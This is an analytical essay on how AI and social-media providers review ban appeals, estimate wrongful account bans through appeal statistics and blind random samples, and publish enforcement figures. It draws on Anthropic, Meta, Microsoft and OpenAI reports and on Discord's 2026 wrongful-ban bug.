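| Suspected fraud or hacking | 5 working days | Data export only | A senior reviewer decides within 2 days |
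| Suspected plan to kill or abuse someone | 2 working days, by a specialist | None | The account stays closed and a senior reviewer decides the next day |

Interim access during an appeal can be worth the risk even when most people who appeal are guilty. Suppose a ban for spam has a 30% chance of being wrong. Being locked out costs an innocent user $40 a day, while a spammer given interim access to a weaker model does $10 of damage a day. If the appeal takes five days, the expected cost is 0.3 × $200, or $60, for keeping the account closed and 0.7 × $50, or $35, for interim access. To stop spammers from appealing every ban to gain five more days, the provider could offer interim access only once per person and only for accounts at least a month old.

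The person reviewing an appeal should have taken no part in the ban and shouldn't report to the person who ordered it. She should read the user's explanation and the whole conversation, then write down her own view before seeing the classifier's score or the first reviewer's reasons. She also needs the power to restore the account herself.

A reviewer who rejects an appeal should answer the user's explanation. "We read your message about the double dose, but the next day you asked how to hide the tablets in his food" gives the user something she can dispute. She might explain that her father refuses to swallow them. A user should get a second review if they have new evidence, and the provider should start one itself if it later finds a fault in the software that flagged them.

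A successful appeal should put the user back where they were. The provider should restore saved conversations, files, custom tools and API keys, and it shouldn't delete any of them while an appeal is possible. It should return unused credits, add the lost days to the subscription and mark the flag as mistaken so it doesn't count against the user later. If it told an employer, a parent or the police about the suspected offence, it should also tell them about the mistake.

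## Counting wrongful bans and publishing the figures

An appeal can correct a wrongful ban only if the user files one. To find out how many of its bans are wrong, a provider also has to review the accounts of banned users who never appealed.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned on appeal. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

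| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

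In the latest half-year, more than one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded, and the company reversed fewer than four bans in 1,000. Critics can cite the first figure and defenders the second, but neither is the share of bans that were wrong.

The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and only 3.5 appeals were made for every 100 bans. The 0.37% includes only bans that users appealed and Anthropic agreed were wrong, which means assuming that the about 11 million users who didn't appeal were guilty. Many of them probably were, but an innocent person may also not appeal because they miss the email, expect no answer or open an account with another company instead.

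The totals may not cover the same people, since someone banned in late June may appeal in July. Some overturned bans may also have been correct.

### How a provider can restore accounts and still leave most mistakes standing

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly banned users appeal, and 5% of the other 950 do too, which makes 25 appeals from innocent users and about 47 from guilty ones. Reviewers grant 80% of the appeals from innocent users and 5% of those from guilty users, so they restore the accounts of 20 innocent users and about two guilty ones.

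Of the bans, 5% were wrong, and 30 of the 50 innocent users are still locked out. About 31% of appeals succeed, but using that figure as the error rate would greatly overstate how many bans were wrong. Using the share of all bans that were overturned, 2.2%, would understate it.

Now suppose the reviewers become careless and grant only 20% of the good appeals. The share of appeals that succeed falls from 31% to about 10%, and 45 innocent users remain locked out instead of 30. The accuracy of the bans hasn't changed, but the provider could present the lower share as proof that it had improved.

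If all overturns were correct, the number of wrongful bans would be:

wrongful bans = overturns ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of wrongly banned users who appeal or the share of those appeals that succeed, so outsiders can only guess at both, and the published figures fit very different guesses equally well. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them succeeded, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of them succeeded, there would have been 840,000, or 7.4%.

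### What could explain the jump in 2026

Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose about eightfold between the last two half-years, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Its detection may have become less accurate, perhaps because a single faulty rule banned many innocent users at once. Its reviewers may instead have become better at recognising innocent users, in which case the higher overturn rate is good news. More of the bans may also have been over age or country, where a user can disprove a mistake with a document far more easily than they can disprove an accusation of bad intent.

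Slow answers to old appeals are an unlikely explanation. In the previous half-year, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, a success rate of 3.3%. At that rate, the 398,000 new appeals would have produced about 13,000 overturns, which leaves 29,000 unexplained. Even if all the earlier appeals that hadn't succeeded were still waiting in January, 58% of them would have had to succeed to account for those 29,000.

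A rise in mistakes seems somewhat more likely than better reviewing, because reviewers with eight times as many appeals have less time for each. But Anthropic may have hired more reviewers or let software restore accounts in simple cases.

### How fake accounts swell the total

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans is a count of accounts, so it can exceed the number of people punished. One of the proxy networks Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts, and banning that single business would add all of them to the total.

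Facebook's figures vary even more. Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). The increase of about 400 million is not evidence that Facebook became stricter with real people.

Anthropic's total also includes bans on people in unsupported countries. Its reports for late 2024 and early 2025 listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. From the following half-year, they also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans then, or may only have described them more fully. The total for that half-year was still 1.45 million, so the change can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million in the next one.

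Counting bans on fake accounts can also hide wrongful bans on real people. Suppose a provider bans 1 million accounts, 10,000 of them wrongly, so 1% of its bans are wrong. It then bans another 9 million accounts, all of them fake. Now only 0.1% of its bans are wrong, but the same 10,000 people are still locked out.

### Checking a random sample of bans

The most direct way to count wrongful bans is to have experienced reviewers judge a random sample of all bans again, whether or not the users appealed. The reviewers shouldn't know the original decisions, so the provider can mix in accounts that it investigated and left open.

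If the reviewers find 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the best estimate is that 2% of all bans are wrong. Another sample might by chance have contained 14 mistakes or 27. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the margin of error, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of mistakes in the sample, n is the number of bans in it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 mistakes in 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. For a provider with 11.4 million bans, that would mean between 148,000 and 350,000 wrongful bans. The range is still wide, but it doesn't depend on a guess about who appeals. At 20 minutes per case, reviewing the 1,000 cases would take one person about two months.

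If reviewers find no mistakes in a sample of 1,000 bans, the true share of wrongful bans could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 34,000 people out of 11.4 million.

Meta already uses this method for posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content the company has acted against, and that the company reports the result as a 95% range. Two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

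The extra reviewers matter because mistakes in the check can be more common than wrongful bans. Suppose 0.1% of bans are wrong, but the reviewers mistakenly clear 1% of guilty users. They will report that about 1.1% of bans are wrong, about 11 times the true figure. A provider should have a second person look at every apparent wrongful ban before counting it.

A single random sample can also miss a serious problem with a rarely used rule. If a provider bans 990,000 accounts as fake and 10,000 for violence, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten violence bans. The provider should draw a separate sample for each rule, estimate the mistakes under each and add them up.

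Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the same procedure for posts. Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, so Meta measures precision separately for each. If a chatbot company banned 990,000 accounts as fake and 10,000 for violence, and found error rates of 0.1% and 10%, it would estimate 990 wrongful fake-account bans and 1,000 wrongful violence bans. About 0.2% of all its bans would be wrong, but one in ten users banned for violence would be innocent.

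For cases that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as who owned log4j's television, the provider could write to the users in the sample, including those who hadn't appealed, and ask for their side.

### Test accounts and trial runs

A provider can also have its staff open accounts and use them innocently, as a nurse, a crime novelist or a penetration tester might. If the software bans one of these accounts, the provider knows the ban is wrong.

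Test accounts are a poor way to estimate the overall rate of wrongful bans. If 1 in 1,000 innocent users loses an account each year, 1,000 test accounts would produce one wrongful ban in a year on average, and many such tests would produce none. The staff using these accounts may also write less strangely than real customers. Test accounts are better for trying out cases the provider already worries about.

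A provider could also test its appeals process by banning 200 innocent test accounts and appealing each ban without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers restored 120, the provider would know that they grant about 60% of valid appeals, a figure that ordinary appeal statistics can't provide.

Before a new rule takes effect, the provider can run it for a few weeks without enforcing it, as Anthropic did with its newer classifiers, and have reviewers check a sample of the accounts the rule would have banned. If 300 out of 1,000 turn out to belong to innocent users, none of those users will have lost their accounts.

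Real misusers keep their accounts during a trial run. That is acceptable for a rule against bulk advertising, but for suspected weapon-building, reviewers should look at every flagged account immediately, and the existing blocks should stay in place throughout the trial.

### A fault that ran for weeks at Discord

Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, wrongly banned thousands of users for weeks in 2026. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and its staff review the matches. In a statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord said it had meant to pause a user's uploads during that review, but a bug banned the account instead and kept the ban in place even after staff had cleared the user. Discord said the bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards, plus 200 more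 over the first weekend of July.

Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord suspended people over harmless pictures, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories, which show a player's belongings in a grid. One user said Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also lists spreadsheets.

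The weekend that exposed the bug was probably no worse than earlier ones. Even if the wrongful bans began on 1 May, 8,200 by early July is about 130 a day, or 260 in an average weekend. But the 200 users banned that weekend had all posted pictures that looked like grids, so they could notice the pattern and complain together. Users banned earlier had posted other harmless images, and each may have thought the mistake was a one-off.

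Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), so the bug affected roughly 1 in 24,000 of them. A fault that small would hardly change the company's total number of bans. It also wouldn't raise the reviewers' error rate, because they had correctly cleared the accounts. A trial run would have missed it too if Discord had tested only the image matching and not what happened to accounts afterwards.

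A much simpler check would have worked. Every day, Discord could have compared the list of users its reviewers had cleared with the list of users still banned, and investigated anyone on both. Chatbot companies could easily do the same, and also look for accounts whose owners have won an appeal but still can't log in.

Discord said it had restored everyone affected. Windows Central points out that other X users disputed this in a note attached to the company's post.

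Even companies that regularly measure their mistakes can have faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives very briefly in late 2025. Meta could report the size of the increase because it was already estimating its false positives.

### Letting outsiders check

Discord and Meta judged their own mistakes, and a company that does this may be tempted to count doubtful cases in its favour. An outside auditor could draw the sample from the complete list of bans, so that the company couldn't leave out embarrassing ones. The auditor's staff would have to read private conversations, but they could do this on the company's systems and take away only the totals.

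European law already requires some audits. KPMG explains that under the Digital Services Act, services with more than 45 million monthly EU users must have an outside auditor assess their compliance every year. Google (2025) has published an audit of Google Play. ChatGPT is about to join this group, but Anthropic calculated that Claude was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

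An audit of this kind checks whether a company has met its legal duties, such as running a complaints system. The company could pass without anyone estimating how many of its bans were wrong. Regulators could fix this by asking auditors to review a random sample of bans during the same visit.

Outside bodies that settle individual disputes provide another check, though not yet for chatbots. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about suspended accounts, but only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its decisions can't be used to estimate how many bans are wrong, because the people who take a dispute that far are even less typical of banned users than those who appeal to the company.

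### What other companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or overturns. OpenAI does publish figures on enforcement in the EU, including for ordinary ChatGPT.

In those European figures, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a total of the suspensions would include people who never lost access. It can also record several actions against a single item, for example when it removes a shared conversation and closes the account.

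In its European report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that the violations behind an account termination are typically determined by manual review, and that people also review appeals. If that is still true, it is more reassuring than anything on the company's help pages. But the report's section on accuracy and error rates gives no error rate for terminations. It cites only a 42% improvement in an internal test of a moderation model, which doesn't show whether wrongful bans are rare or common.

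Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. The headline numbers in Google's *Transparency Center* cover blocked adverts, web pages removed from search results and deleted videos, including 20.7 million that YouTube removed in the second half of 2025. A banned Gemini user cannot learn from these figures how many people lost access to Gemini.

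Microsoft comes closer to publishing useful figures. Microsoft (2025) reports that it restricted access to Bing's image generator 8,253 times in the first half of 2025, each time because it believed a user had tried to get round the safety system. It received 3,711 appeals, or 45 for every 100 restrictions. Anthropic received 3.5 for every 100 bans, perhaps because fake accounts rarely appeal. But Microsoft's appeals come from the whole world, one person may have appealed several times, and Microsoft doesn't say how many appeals succeeded.

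A year later, Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* counted 1,817 appeals over image and video generation, again without giving their outcomes. Microsoft says it tracks the precision and error rate of Bing's classifiers, but it doesn't publish either. It also argues that Bing's AI features mostly don't carry out "content moderation" as the Act defines it.

Meta gives the clearest figures on its own mistakes, though they cover posts rather than accounts. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one in 11 of the actions Facebook took against posts was wrong.

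Meta has also reported its mistakes as a share of all posts, which sounds much better. It said that it had mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts all removals at less than 1% of posts, nearly a tenth of removals could still have been wrong. Nightingale, in a Post Millennial article, reports at least 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months.

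Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts. The board could usefully ask Meta for the same precision figure for banned accounts.

| Company | What it counts | What it publishes about mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans worldwide | Appeals and overturns, but no error rate |
| OpenAI | Enforcement in the EU, with warnings included among suspensions | No error rate for terminations in its 2024 report |
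| Google | Enforcement on five other services, not Gemini | Nothing about Gemini in its main EU report |
| Microsoft | Restrictions on Bing's image generator in early 2025 | Appeals without outcomes |
| Meta | Removed posts and fake accounts | Precision for posts, but not for accounts |

### Why European error rates don't settle the matter

The European Commission requires online services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. These reports come out once a year, or twice a year for the largest services, and since February 2026 companies have had to use a common template for them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says the template makes it easy to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms.

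The companies' mistakes are still hard to compare. TikTok (2025) claims an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, while Meta reports a precision of about 91% on Facebook a year later. These figures do not establish that Facebook makes ten times as many mistakes, because an accuracy figure can include correct decisions to leave harmless posts alone, which are numerous and mostly easy, and each company judges its decisions by its own rules.

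The European template suits chatbots even less well, and Anthropic says the format is "not always suitable" for Claude. The company's European report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, so a low error rate there might not count people banned over private conversations. An error rate for automated systems may also leave out mistakes by human reviewers who confirmed bans.

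### The figures an outsider needs

An outsider can judge a provider without hundreds of categories. The table shows most of the figures needed, using the example of an invented company that banned 3.45 million accounts in half a year.

| | Fake accounts | Unsupported countries | Misuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bans | 3,000,000 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Bans that no person reviewed first | 2,990,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 |
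| Mistakes found in a blind sample | 20 in 10,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 40 in 1,000 |
| Estimated wrongful bans | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 95% interval | 3,900–9,300 | 8,400–17,000 | 1,500–2,700 |
| Appeals against these bans | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 600 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Median days to answer an appeal | 20 | 12 | 6 |

The counts of appeals and overturns have to cover bans issued in that half-year, even if the appeals were decided later. Fake accounts need a larger sample because even a tiny error rate across 3 million accounts affects many people. The company should also publish the number of active accounts, a breakdown by language where the samples are large enough, and, for any fault like Discord's, the start and end dates and the number of people affected.

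A company should also estimate how much misuse it missed, because it could avoid all wrongful bans by never banning anyone. Meta publishes such an estimate alongside its precision figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08%. The estimate would be much rougher for a rare offence on a chatbot.

An abuser couldn't use any of these numbers to find out which wording gets past a classifier. A company has more reason to fear headlines about wrongly banning 20,000 people, especially if its rivals don't count their wrongful bans and so appear to have made none. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every large provider.

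If the invented company published only what Anthropic does, outsiders would know that 11.5% of appeals succeeded and that the company overturned 0.13% of its bans. The full table would also show that about 4% of the people it banned for misuse were innocent, and that no more than about half of those innocent people got their accounts back. It would show, too, that the company's location checks probably caused more wrongful bans than anything else, a problem the company could fix without making its misuse classifiers more lenient.
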